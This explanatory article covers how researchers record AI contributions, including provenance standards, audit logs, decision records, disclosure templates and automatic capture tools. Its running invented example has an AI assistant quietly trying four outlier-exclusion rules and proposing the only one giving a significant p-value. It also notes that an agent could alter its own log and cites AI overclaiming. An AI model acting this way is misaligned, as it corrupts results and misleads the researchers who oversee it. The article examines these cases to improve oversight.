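# Recording AI contributions to research: provenance, audit logs and the responsible person

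## What a record of AI contributions is for

A record of AI contributions is a set of notes, files or logs, kept during a research project, that lets someone later work out what AI systems produced for the project and what people did with it. An AI contribution is any output produced for the project that could change it, such as a block of code, a hypothesis, a paragraph or a proposed correction to the data. It counts whether the researchers accept, alter or reject it.

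An invented example shows why such a record is useful. A research team has measurements from 412 samples and wants to know whether a treatment changes them. The first test gives a p-value of 0.08, meaning that if the treatment did nothing, a difference at least this large would appear 8% of the time. Researchers conventionally call an effect statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. An AI assistant then suggests dropping 14 samples as outliers, meaning values so far from the rest that they may be errors, and a researcher agrees. With the remaining 398 samples, the p-value is 0.03, so the effect is now significant, and the team publishes it.

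A reader of the paper could quite possibly learn that 14 samples were excluded, since a careful methods section lists exclusions. The paper may also state that the team used AI. The publisher Frontiers offers a template for such a statement in *Be transparent*, with blanks for the tool, the task, the stage of the work, the inputs and the person who checked the outputs. Filled in for this team and shortened, it might read: "We used an AI assistant to support statistical analysis. The authors checked all outputs." That statement could be entirely true, and the reader still would not know that the assistant proposed the exclusion, whether it had already computed the 0.08, or whether the researcher looked at the 14 samples before agreeing.

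If the team has shared its data and code, a sceptical reader can restore the 14 samples and see that the result is no longer significant. This check is very valuable, but a statement about AI use is not evidence that readers will be able to run it. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* reports that papers disclosing AI use do not reliably share code or data, even when the disclosure names a tool and describes its purpose.

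Who proposed the exclusion affects what the p-value means, though not whether the 14 samples should have been excluded. Suppose the assistant ran twenty versions of the analysis and put forward the one with a p-value below 0.05. If the treatment does nothing, twenty independent tests have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one such result. Twenty analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still more than the 5% a reader assumes. If the assistant proposed the exclusion, a reader who distrusts it also has reason to ask what other parts of the dataset the assistant cleaned.

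### How many researchers use AI

Most researchers use AI in their work, at least sometimes. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that 68% of the more than 2,600 researchers Oxford University Press surveyed worldwide use chatbots on the open web for their research. According to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 15% of the same survey's respondents in science, technology and medicine never use AI tools in their research, compared with 18% in the social sciences and 35% in the arts and humanities. Three-quarters of all respondents had not used agentic AI in the past year, meaning systems that take many steps by themselves, such as writing and running code.

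Other surveys found similar figures, though their questions differed. Springer Nature received 10,480 responses from 117 countries in March 2026, and its announcement, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that nearly 50% of respondents frequently use AI for information gathering and editing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists use some form of AI every day. Publishers and an AI company ran these surveys, and people with an interest in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the approximate level of use.

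In the Oxford survey, only 36% of researchers keep records of their AI use during their research, and 74% are unclear about what they should disclose. Research Agenda reports that among 1,119 respondents who had published an article in the previous year, 42% said the journal had asked whether they used AI, 40% said it had not, and the rest were unsure.

### Provenance, audit logs, version history and accountability

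Provenance is the recorded history of how a result was produced, including the inputs, the steps, and the people or tools involved. People usually read it backwards, for example from a published p-value of 0.03 to the statistical test, then to a table of 398 samples, then to the step that removed 14 rows from the original 412. If the AI assistant also suggested a different statistical test and the researcher rejected it, that suggestion is not on this path, so someone tracing the result will not find it.

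An audit log records events in time order so that someone other than its makers can check what happened. In the outlier case, it would show that the assistant opened the data file at 14:02 and proposed the exclusion at 14:05, and that the researcher accepted at 14:06. It would also include the rejected test. But such a log doesn't record what a decision was based on. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail*, an article about business software, gives the example of a recruiter who may make the final hiring decision based on a summary written by an AI system, while an ordinary log will contain the approval but not what the recruiter saw or what the summary left out. Similarly, the one minute between the proposed exclusion and its acceptance suggests that the researcher may not have looked at the samples, but doesn't settle whether they did.

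Version history is the sequence of saved states of a file, usually with a name, a time and a short comment attached to each change. Programmers have long kept it for code, using tools such as Git. In this example, it would show that one line, which removes 14 rows, was added to the analysis script. The change would be under the researcher's name because the researcher saved the file. A reader would see exactly what changed but could easily be wrong about where the change came from.

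Accountability means that a particular person answers for a piece of work and has to explain or correct it when something turns out to be wrong. *Core principles of responsible generative AI usage in research* (Knöchel, Schweizer and colleagues, 2025) presents eight principles agreed on by 16 experts. Under one of them, only humans are accountable for published work, because AI systems are not liable agents and nobody can sanction them for their errors. A good record gives the accountable person and their critics evidence to argue from, but a project can have a flawless log and nobody who answers for it. It can also have a named author who kept no log.

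### The example in the PROV standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for provenance in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out its data model. Everything in the model belongs to one of three classes, which are defined in the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard. An entity is a physical, digital, conceptual or other thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset. An activity is something that takes time and uses, changes or produces entities, such as a run of a statistical test. An agent "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the term is much broader here than in "AI agents".

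Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, explain how these classes relate through a case rather like the outliers. A blogger, Betty, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She traces the chart back to the step that drew it, then to a table of regional figures, then to the step that compiled the table, and finally to the government dataset and list of regions used in that step. She also finds that a man named Derek carried out both steps on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc.

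The outlier case takes nine lines in a simplified notation:

```
proposal      wasAttributedTo     assistant
assistant     actedOnBehalfOf     researcher
excluding     used                samples-412
excluding     used                proposal
excluding     wasAssociatedWith   researcher
samples-398   wasGeneratedBy      excluding
samples-398   wasDerivedFrom      samples-412
testing       used                samples-398
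p-value       wasGeneratedBy      testing
```

The two sets of samples, the proposal and the p-value are entities. Excluding and testing are activities. The assistant and the researcher are agents, and the second line records the researcher as responsible for whatever the assistant does.

Without the three lines that mention the assistant or the proposal, the other six are still valid PROV and each is still true, but the exclusion looks like the researcher's own idea. The standard doesn't require anyone to include the AI.

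Even the full nine lines contain no reason for the exclusion. A team could add one, because PROV lets people attach their own attributes. They could also link the activity to a "plan", the standard's term for a procedure someone followed, such as an exclusion rule fixed before the data came in. And they could give the agents roles, such as "proposer" and "approver", though Gil and Miles note that PROV defines no roles and leaves them to each application. Teams that use the standard therefore still have to decide what is worth recording.

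### Disclosure, documentation and the decision record

Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, defines disclosure as a brief statement that the authors used generative AI, usually with the tool's name and general purpose. Documentation is a structured record of how AI entered the work, from the task and input to how the researchers used and checked the output. Cwik argues that a disclosure can satisfy a journal's policy and still leave readers unable to assess the work. Cwik recommends documentation in proportion to the use. Spell-checking needs a line or two, while anything that touches the analysis, as the outlier suggestion does, needs the extended form. Researchers may redact the documentation or keep it private where prompts contain patient data or unpublished manuscripts.

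Cwik's own article shows what documentation adds to a disclosure. Cwik surveyed existing policies using Elicit, an AI tool for searching literature, and 253 sources passed its screening. A disclosure would have amounted to "Elicit supported the literature search". The documentation shows that Elicit could not process all 253 sources in its final synthesis, which therefore covered only the 200 with the highest screening scores. A software limit and a software ranking thus removed 53 sources, which is similar to an assistant removing 14 samples. Cwik acknowledges the framework's weakness, which is that one person developed it and nobody has yet tested whether researchers find it usable or whether it improves transparency.

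A decision record is narrower than documentation. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, observes that journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. Documentation lists uses of AI, so an afternoon with the assistant could become a single entry such as "data cleaning and statistical tests, outputs reviewed". In a decision record, each choice has its own entry, so the team would record the exclusion of the 14 samples separately, with who proposed it, who accepted it and why. The two overlap, since Cwik's extended form also has a field for whether AI influenced the methods or conclusions, but a team could fill in that field for the whole afternoon without mentioning the outliers.

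Published papers seldom contain such a record. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The review found that the papers routinely name the model but almost never record the methodological decisions it influenced. The network promotes its own recording protocol, so it has an interest in reporting this gap, but the finding is consistent with what journals ask for.

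Publishers have begun to give advice that goes beyond disclosure. In *Ensure accountability*, Frontiers tells researchers to document, for high-impact uses, which decisions were theirs and which outputs came from AI. That division can be awkward, as in the outlier case, where the proposal was an AI output and the decision was the researcher's, so both labels are correct. In *Stay traceable*, Frontiers recommends a version-controlled log of what AI contributed at each stage. It supplies a prompt that tells the chatbot to write the log entry at the end of a session and then draft the disclosure from it. This is convenient and rightly puts the record before the disclosure, but it means the chatbot writes the first draft of the evidence about its own influence.

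### Two aims

People hope that records of AI contributions will let them find out afterwards what the AI did, and will prevent choices from being settled by its outputs without anyone knowingly making them.

A record good enough for the first aim may not meet the second. The log for the researcher who accepted the exclusion after one minute could be complete, down to the exact wording of the suggestion and the click that approved it. An outsider could then reconstruct the whole episode, which would meet the first aim. But if the researcher clicked without opening the data, the assistant in effect made the choice, and the log accurately records it doing so. Conversely, a laboratory might require a named person to give a written reason before anyone drops a sample, whoever suggested it. That rule could protect the choice quite well but leave no trace that an AI system was involved.

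*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the system to propose what to investigate. On average, they followed up on its output after about one-third of requests, for instance by asking for a check or a revision. They may have checked other output without sending a follow-up message, for example by opening the data file and checking by hand. Someone reading only the transcripts could not tell whether they had.

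The two aims therefore need different tests. The first can be tested by asking an outsider to identify the AI's contributions from the record, then comparing the answer with what happened. Testing the second would require comparing researchers who keep records with those who do not, to see whether the record-keepers catch more of the suggestions they ought to refuse.

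## What each entry should say: purpose, phase, person and outcome

An entry in a record of AI contributions describes a single contribution and what the researchers did with it. Templates differ in wording, but most include some mixture of eight fields: the purpose, the phase of the research, the model and version, the input, the output, its disposition (whether the researchers accepted, revised, rejected or deferred it), the check they performed and the person responsible. The table below fills in these fields for the suggestion about the 14 outliers, with details invented where the example left them open. The right-hand column holds a version of the entry that would be useless to almost anyone.

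| Field | Full entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check the data behind the first treatment test for measurement errors | Data analysis |
| Phase | Data cleaning, after the first test gave p = 0.08 | Analysis |
| Model and version | Assistant A, version 4.1, web interface, running code, 12 May 2026 | Assistant A |
| Input | Data file with all 412 samples and their treatment groups; result of the first test; the request "check this for problems" | Study data, nothing confidential |
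| Output | 14:05: unrequested proposal to drop 14 samples (list attached) more than 2.5 standard deviations from their group's average. The assistant had tried four exclusion rules, and only this one gave a p-value below 0.05 | Suggestions for data cleaning |
| Disposition | 14:06: accepted unchanged, as "a standard outlier rule" | Used where appropriate |
| Check | None before acceptance. On 13 May, reran the test without the 14 samples (p = 0.03) and with them (p = 0.08). Nobody has compared them with the instrument log | Reviewed by the authors |
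| Responsible person | M. Varga | The research team |

Everything in the right-hand column could be true, and it would partly satisfy a journal. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that two medical journals now require every published manuscript to state which AI tools the authors used and for which tasks. "Assistant A, for data analysis" names a tool and a task.

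The full entry is rather embarrassing for M. Varga, who accepted the proposal within a minute and checked it the next day, but it is still a good entry. If people feel they can't write "none" in the check field, they will write "reviewed by the authors" instead.

### What each field is for

The purpose is what the researcher wanted from the assistant. People often enter a category such as "data analysis", which almost any output would fit. A purpose is narrow enough if someone can compare the output with it and notice that the assistant went further. Here the researcher wanted a check for measurement errors and got a proposal that changed the main result. Such a mismatch is easier to notice if the researcher states the purpose first, and *Stay traceable* supplies an opening prompt for setting out the project, the stage and the tasks the chatbot must keep to. Kretschmer's own disclosure in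 *On AI Disclosures* (2026) is a good example of narrow purposes. Kretschmer used a chatbot to find examples of other computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedent on reasoning under uncertainty, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography.

An entry can state the purpose of a task clearly without explaining why the researcher gave it to an AI system. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that delegating a task to AI is a methodological decision, so researchers should have to explain it, as they would explain the choice of a statistical test. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a study of disclosures in computer science, notes in its coding rules that researchers rarely state a reason for choosing AI.

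The phase matters because the same act can be sound at one point in a project and suspect at another. Dropping samples under an exclusion rule is ordinary practice if the team set the rule before the data arrived, but a team that chose the rule after a first test gave p = 0.08 may have chosen it to get a significant result. Phase labels often don't show this difference. An editorial table from The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, lists outlier detection under data cleaning, while Electv Training's *AIR* (2026), a chart of AI use across the research process, puts data cleaning under analysis. Neither label shows whether the first test had already been run, so the full entry includes that.

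Readers need the model and version to repeat a request, or to check whether it was run on a release later found to be faulty. People commonly give only a brand name, which is not enough. The journal policy *AI and authorship* asks for the tool, the model or version where available, the provider and the date or period of use. The qualification "where available" is sensible. When Cwik used the search tool Elicit to survey policies, its interface displayed no version, so Cwik recorded the tool's name, the subscription plan, the date and the workflow, and kept the exported report. A date is a poor substitute for a version number, but it narrows down which version was running.

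The input is whatever material the assistant could see. This field often contains only an assurance about privacy, such as "no sensitive data". Cwik accepts such an assurance for language polishing. For uses that could affect the substance of the work, Cwik asks for the source of the input, its sensitivity and any redactions, along with the exact prompt, a redacted version or at least the type of prompt. In the outlier case, it matters that the input showed which samples had received the treatment and that the first test had narrowly missed significance. Without this information, the assistant could still have proposed a bad exclusion, but it couldn't have chosen one for its effect on the p-value.

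The entry should include or link to the assistant's unedited output, along with any alternatives it tried. The usual mistake is to describe what ended up in the paper instead. If the assistant tried four exclusion rules and the entry mentions only the one that gave a p-value of 0.03, a reader would assume it was the only one tried.

The disposition field is where a record most easily becomes a list of successes, because people tend to forget suggestions they turned down. Some templates make this worse. The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) includes a fill-in sentence that ends with "I modified the outputs in" and a blank. A researcher who accepted the output unchanged or discarded it has to rewrite the sentence. The reason for the decision belongs in this field too, even a weak one like "a standard outlier rule", so that a critic can ask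 whose standard it was.

The check is what someone did to find out whether the output was right, and what they found. It has to suit the output. For a statistical claim, *Ensure accountability* recommends rerunning the calculation with code and comparing it with the raw data. M. Varga reran the test and got 0.03 again, but this only shows that the assistant's arithmetic was correct. Whether the 14 samples are errors depends on the instrument, and nobody has looked at its log. An entry that read "statistics independently reproduced" would be accurate but misleading.

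The last field should name one person. Researchers often enter "the research team" instead, but a question addressed to a whole team may get no reply. The person responsible for an output may not be the person who checked it, and *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* likewise uses separate labels for human oversight and responsibility. Under its coding rules, a statement that the authors used AI only for polishing is not enough to infer oversight.

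All eight fields are easier to fill in on the day the AI is used. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* points out that researchers use AI informally at many stages of a project and may later be unable to reconstruct exactly what they did. M. Varga would probably remember the 14 samples a year later, but perhaps not the three rejected rules.

### The available vocabularies

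Free text is hard to compare across projects, so several groups have proposed standard terms. One approach is to borrow the terms that journals already use for people's contributions. Many publishers use CRediT, a list of 14 roles, to show what each author did. The roles include conceptualization, formal analysis, software and writing the original draft. According to Dublin Core, the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, maintains the list. The Rochester guidelines turn CRediT roles into headings for AI use. The AID Framework, described in C&RL News, has similar headings and adds others, such as translation and privacy.

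Authors already know these headings, which is an advantage, but CRediT's designers had human contributors in mind. Xexéo (2026) observes in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that CRediT classifies whole roles and can't describe what happened to one section or paragraph. Readers can also assume that a person credited with "formal analysis" exercised some judgment, but when the contributor is an AI system, they need to know who exercised that judgment.

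AIR, a chart made by Electv Training and hosted by the University of Huddersfield, grades the degree of AI involvement in research. It divides research into seven stages, from discovery to evaluation, and gives each a band from A0 to A4. A0 means no AI. In A1 the AI helps with comprehension or clarity, in A2 it explores alternatives or critiques ideas, in A3 it automates tasks under human control, and in A4 it materially shapes outputs or decisions. The outlier suggestion fits three bands. Proposing a way to analyse the data is A2, and cleaning data under human review is A3. If M. Varga accepted the suggestion without looking, the AI in effect made an analytical decision, which is A4. Choosing between these bands requires the information that an entry would contain, so a band is better as a summary of entries than as a replacement for them.

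Xexéo argues that no single scale is enough, because the things people want to know vary independently. For example, whether a person or an AI system wrote a passage does not determine how thoroughly it was reviewed. *A Faceted Proposal* therefore describes form, generation and evaluation separately, with intent, control and traceability as optional additions. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) goes further and does not calculate any overall "AI share". Its reports on finished collaborations list human and AI contributions in two columns, because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and an author's final acceptance have no common unit. This seems right, since the outlier suggestion might be one line of code in a project of several thousand, yet it decided whether the main result was significant.

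Other formats, such as AI Usage Cards, describe a whole project or paper. Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues introduced the cards in a 2023 paper, and the University of Göttingen's *What Are AI Usage Cards?* explains the current version. Authors fill in a web form with sections on project details, methods and experiments, writing and presentation, and ethics and limitations. According to the guide, "We used AI for writing assistance" is not an adequate disclosure, and authors should name the task, its scope and how they checked the output. They answer in prose, so a card may include everything in the full entry above or very little of it.

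The file aidecl.yaml is a declaration of AI use that both people and software can read, kept in a project's folder alongside the code or text. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* introduces the format and ends with a completed declaration for the article itself. This example names the model (Gemini 3.1) and a responsible officer, and records the level of use as "moderate", the proportion as "mostly human" and the computing time as 0.05 hours. A checking tool flags contradictions, such as a project that claims to have used no AI but lists three models. The example has a small inconsistency, because it includes image generation among the purposes for which the team used Gemini but lists only drafting and editing as activities. It has no field for individual suggestions or what became of them.

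The AI Provenance Passport comes closer to the eight fields. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'*, proposes six domains: the system and how people accessed it; the research stage, task and degree of autonomy; the input and any data exposure; what happened to the output; human verification and responsibility; and controls for integrity, privacy and reproducibility. Each passport would have a short public summary, a machine-readable data layer and restricted evidence for auditors. The amount of detail would depend on how important, autonomous and risky the AI use was. Mohiyeddini presents the passport as a framework for evaluation and calls for pilots to measure, among other things, how quickly and accurately people fill it in.

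Trattner's decision record has the smallest unit of all, a single choice.

| Vocabulary | What it describes | How the exclusion would appear |
|---|---|---|
| CRediT roles | A contributor's part in a paper | AI use under "data curation" or "formal analysis" |
| AIR bands | A stage of the research | A2, A3 or A4 for analysis |
| AI Usage Card | A paper, thesis or other product | Perhaps a sentence under methods and experiments |
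| aidecl.yaml | A whole project | An activity and a general level of use |
| AI Provenance Passport | Consequential uses of AI | Stage, task, disposition and verification |
| Decision record | A choice | The exclusion itself, as a choice that AI shaped |

### Who proposed it, and did anyone ask?

Muellerklein's *TRACE* describes an open-source protocol that records who had an idea, which version history doesn't show. Muellerklein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the protocol while trying to document AI's role in their own research. It runs beside an AI tool and records methodological decisions, contributions and corrections. For each decision, its central structure, the decision chain, records whether a person or an AI system proposed the approach, whether the proposal was proactive or requested, and whether it was accepted, revised or rejected.

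For the outliers, the chain would be "AI, proactive, accepted". If M. Varga had instead typed "which samples could we drop to get below 0.05?", the chain would be "AI, requested, accepted", and a reader should be much more suspicious of M. Varga than of the assistant. But an innocent request to look for faulty samples would produce the same chain, so a reader would still need the wording of the request.

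Muellerklein reports results from five Berkeley research projects, in fields from environmental policy to computational linguistics. People directed and AI carried out 74% of the contributions. People corrected or overrode the AI's work in over 12% of cases. Humans and AI systems proposed decisions at roughly equal rates. The patterns varied between projects.

The 74% doesn't show that people had the ideas. If M. Varga agrees to the exclusion and tells the assistant to go ahead, a human has directed the step and an AI has executed it, even though the AI thought of it. The roughly equal rates of proposal suggest that this could be common. Muellerklein treats the rate of intervention as a measure of how reliable the AI is on each project, but it also measures the researchers' attention. A team that accepts everything within a minute will have a very low rate, and so will a team whose assistant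 makes no mistakes. To tell these teams apart, someone would have to check a sample of the accepted contributions independently.

A second system has the same name. In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) derive five principles for AI-assisted research from 2,139 actions, which they extracted with the help of language models from 617 papers on software engineering and security. Practices for recording and sharing what happened were the largest group, at 35% of the actions. Their software records, for each piece of work, what the researcher asked of an AI agent, what the agent chose, what someone checked and who accepted the result. Work is shown as unaccepted until someone accepts it. This helps with deferred suggestions, which otherwise tend to enter a project without a decision. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the software in their own work, but are still planning their study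 comparing teams with and without it.

### How many questions each kind of record can answer

Bansal and Gangwani's *CreditMap* compares several kinds of record. CreditMap extends the PROV standard with nine CRediT-compatible roles for AI contributions and stores them in a ledger protected against later changes. Across 45 recorded sessions, it captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 for CRediT. Translating a session into CRediT lost an average of three distinctions about who had done what.

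Bansal and Gangwani then put together 250 questions about provenance with known answers, and measured how many could be answered correctly from each kind of record:

| Record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full CreditMap ledger | 94% |
| Roles and timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| CRediT | 18% |
| Yes/no disclosure | 0% |

Specific roles account for most of the gain, raising the score from 18% to 68%. A timeline adds only four more points, and the rest of the ledger adds 22. A bare statement that AI was used scores zero because it contains no information about who did what. The scores depend on the choice of questions, and CRediT would have scored higher on a set that asked only which people had contributed. The test shows how much information each format can carry when the record is complete and correct, but not how much would remain if M. Varga filled in the ledger from memory.

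Bansal and Gangwani also used four language models to simulate how reviewers react to such ledgers. The simulated reviewers rated attribution 3.31 standard deviations fairer with CreditMap, and their trust rose by 0.55 standard deviations. An effect of 3.31 is far larger than is usual in research on people, which suggests that the models were responding to an obvious cue. Bansal and Gangwani call the smaller effects on rigour, reproducibility and overall recommendation exploratory until someone repeats the study with humans.

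### How much to log

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* notes broad agreement that researchers should disclose AI use, but not about which contributions should be disclosed. The sharpest disagreement is over ideas. The editorial table from The Scholarly Kitchen requires a declaration and a high level of scrutiny for data cleaning, so it would cover the outliers. It requires neither for generating research questions and refining hypotheses, on the grounds that coming up with ideas doesn't affect reproducibility and that responsibility lies in the final design and execution. Trattner, by contrast, wants the decision record to cover the choice of what to study, because AI systems now help researchers make that choice.

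The table's reasoning holds for a single experiment. Even if an assistant suggested the hypothesis, anyone can repeat the test and check the result. But repeating the test won't reveal which other questions the assistant raised, or whether the team tried five of them and published one. There may also be an effect across many teams, since Cwik cites evidence that AI assistance can improve individuals' creative work while making the collective output less diverse. If hundreds of laboratories ask similar systems what to investigate, each study could be reproducible while the field as a whole neglects the questions those systems seldom suggest. Nobody could detect this from papers that don't record where their questions came from. Trattner's position is therefore more convincing, at least for records that stay with the project.

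A separate objection is the work that logging requires. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, call logging every interaction "neither practical nor necessary". They would instead have researchers state which models they used, for what purposes, how they verified the outputs and what human judgment they applied. They make an exception for prompts that shape results systematically, such as an instruction for extracting data from hundreds of papers. Such a prompt is part of the method, so researchers should document it as carefully as any other procedure and publish its exact wording if readers can't fully evaluate the work without it.

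Their own disclosure follows this advice. It gives the months in which they used Claude, the tasks, and the date and temperature (a setting for randomness) of their tests on six models. One task was "identifying structural improvements", and the disclosure doesn't list which ones they adopted. This is surely enough detail for the structure of an article. But the outlier team could answer the same four questions just as briefly and leave out the 14 samples, unless it took the question about human judgment seriously.

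The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that publishers are wrong to expect more integrity from more detailed reporting, and that demanding but vague requirements have reduced transparency. Kretschmer, by contrast, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and researchers to treat it as part of the research rather than a chore.

Several proposals take a middle position, based on how much the AI mattered. According to Xexéo's summary, the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would make disclosure depend on whether the use was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a global reporting standard under discussion, with support from publishers and ethics bodies. A consultation paper from the International Science Council (2026)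 proposes that the standard distinguish minor assistance from substantive contributions that replace a researcher's own decisions.

Part of the dispute disappears once a team separates what it keeps from what it publishes. The worry that disclosure rules will lead researchers to hide their AI use concerns statements to editors and readers, and applies less to a file that the team keeps for itself. A record can also be useful without an entry for every exchange. A workable rule would be to write an entry whenever a different answer from the AI could have changed what the team did in the study. The 14 samples clearly qualify, as does a hypothesis that the team went on to test, but a corrected comma does not.

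This rule works only if the researcher recognises when it applies. M. Varga took a minute to accept "a standard outlier rule" and may well have considered it routine tidying. People are least likely to write an entry for a suggestion they hardly noticed accepting, which is a good reason to have software save the whole exchange as well.

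## Capturing AI contributions automatically

Software can save an exchange with an AI system as it happens. Reconstructing events later from the files left behind is much harder, as Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tennessee found in *Beyond FAIR Data*. They analysed 118,298 records saved between 2023 and 2026 by an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by scanning a very fine tip across it. They could infer much of what people had done from the settings and times. For instance, two consecutive images of the same area with different settings probably meant that the operator was retrying a measurement. Retries took up 31.8% of the measuring time in the sessions that people seem to have run by hand, more than any other kind of step.

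But the files don't record why the earlier image was judged inadequate before any of these retries. They also have no field showing whether a person, a script or an AI agent was in control. About half of the measuring time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., which suggests that the microscope often ran unattended. Kalinin and colleagues had to infer which measurements were automated from their timing, since automated ones tend to come at regular intervals. For about 80% of the records, they couldn't tell which material was under the tip.

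AI agents make it even less practical to write the record afterwards. Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that documentation has to happen automatically as the work proceeds, and gives the example of an agent that explores 10,000 configurations overnight.

### How PROV-AGENT records a call to a model

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents and describes software that collects the data. The software uses a wrapper, a thin layer of code between a program and the model it calls. The program sends its prompt to the wrapper, which forwards it to the model and returns the response. The wrapper saves the prompt and response, along with the provider, the model's name and settings such as the temperature.

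The programmer also adds one line of code, called a decorator, above each function that the agent can use as a tool. Whenever the tool runs, the decorator saves its inputs and outputs and links the run to the agent. The software also links the run to any model call the tool made. A central service then combines these records with data from ordinary steps, such as simulations, into a single graph in one database. Without the links, the team would have to match separate chat and simulation logs by hand.

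The paper's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that builds a part layer by layer. For each layer, sensors measure the state of the print. A physics simulation on a supercomputer predicts the results of several possible control settings, and another program scores the predictions. An AI agent then sends the scores to a language model (GPT-4o) and chooses a setting. That choice becomes part of the input for the next layer.

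Two layers look like this in the simplified notation used earlier, with the simulation and the scoring merged into one step:

```
scores-1       wasGeneratedBy   simulation-1
simulation-1   used             sensor-data-1
tool-run-1     used             scores-1
tool-run-1     wasInformedBy    model-call-1
decision-1     wasGeneratedBy   tool-run-1

scores-2       wasGeneratedBy   simulation-2
simulation-2   used             sensor-data-2
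tool-run-2     used             scores-2
tool-run-2     used             decision-1
tool-run-2     wasInformedBy    model-call-2
decision-2     wasGeneratedBy   tool-run-2
```

Suppose the agent chose a strange setting for layer 2 and an engineer wants to know why. The engineer starts at decision-2 and goes back to tool-run-2, which produced it. From there, one path leads through the scores to the simulation and the sensor data, which all look normal. Another leads to model-call-2, where the engineer can read the exact prompt and response. The response follows sensibly from the prompt, but the prompt includes the decision for layer 1, which was already odd. The engineer follows decision-1 back to tool-run-1 and model-call-1, and finds that the model had misread the scores for the first layer. Following the same links forwards would show which later layers the error affected. A real print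 can have thousands of layers, so this would be very slow without the graph. The engineer can use the graph to find the right prompt and response, but someone still has to read them and notice the mistake.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They demonstrated five kinds of query on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They didn't measure how often the queries return a complete answer.

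### Three places to capture

The three places to capture AI contributions are a wrapper around the model, a helper process that runs beside the AI tool, and the transcript of the agent's session. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what the record of a tool call should contain: the tool and its input format, the values passed to it, the result, and whatever later used that result. Later use is the hardest to capture because it may happen in another program or in a researcher's head.

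The wrapper stores the exact input and output of every model call that passes through it. If a programmer forgets to wrap a call, the wrapper doesn't record it. It also doesn't record anything a researcher does with the output without calling the model again.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe a research assistant, made by the company they work for, in which a helper process monitors what the agent does to the project. For each action, the application logs the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files the agent read or wrote. Each file is listed with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The agent keeps a separate notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, but it has no tool for writing to the log. One reason for this separation is that the company's earlier benchmark found overclaiming in 31.4%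 of assessments of AI research output. However, the agent could presumably still alter the log, because the log is a plain text file in the project folder and the agent can run commands with the researcher's own permissions.

The log also shows how certain each link between an action and a file is. If a tool names the file it edits, the link is "observed". When the agent runs a script, the application can only compare the folder before and after, and if two actions overlap, it can't tell which one changed a file. It then labels the link "inferred". A link based only on the agent's report is "declared". These labels are useful because without them, a guess would look the same as an observation in the graph.

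Brueckner and colleagues also acknowledge that the log doesn't show what happened inside a command, and that it leaves out jobs on remote machines and some work that the agent's helpers delegate. The most important omission is the software environment, meaning the versions of the programming language and its libraries, and the random seeds. Without these details, even an accurate record of every file may not be enough to rerun the analysis. They cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) whose listed software could be installed. Only 879 reproduced the original result, and missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

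Other tools record the conversation too. *RECAP* (2026) describes a code editor extension that saves AI chats together with every code change, since separate chat logs and version histories don't show which prompt led to which edit. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a background process that labels incoming material as the researcher's idea, the agent's suggestion, an action the agent took by itself, or a suggestion the researcher revised. These labels would be very useful, but the process is itself an AI agent, so they record an AI system's judgment about who had an idea.

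For *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept complete transcripts while one scientist directed a team of AI agents at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. The transcripts contain every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents, along with the old and new text of each edit the agents made with their editing tools. In one session, the lead agent had confirmed a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements. The scientist noticed from a plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then corrected the code. The transcript shows that the scientist found the bug, whereas a log of file changes would show only the agent's fix.

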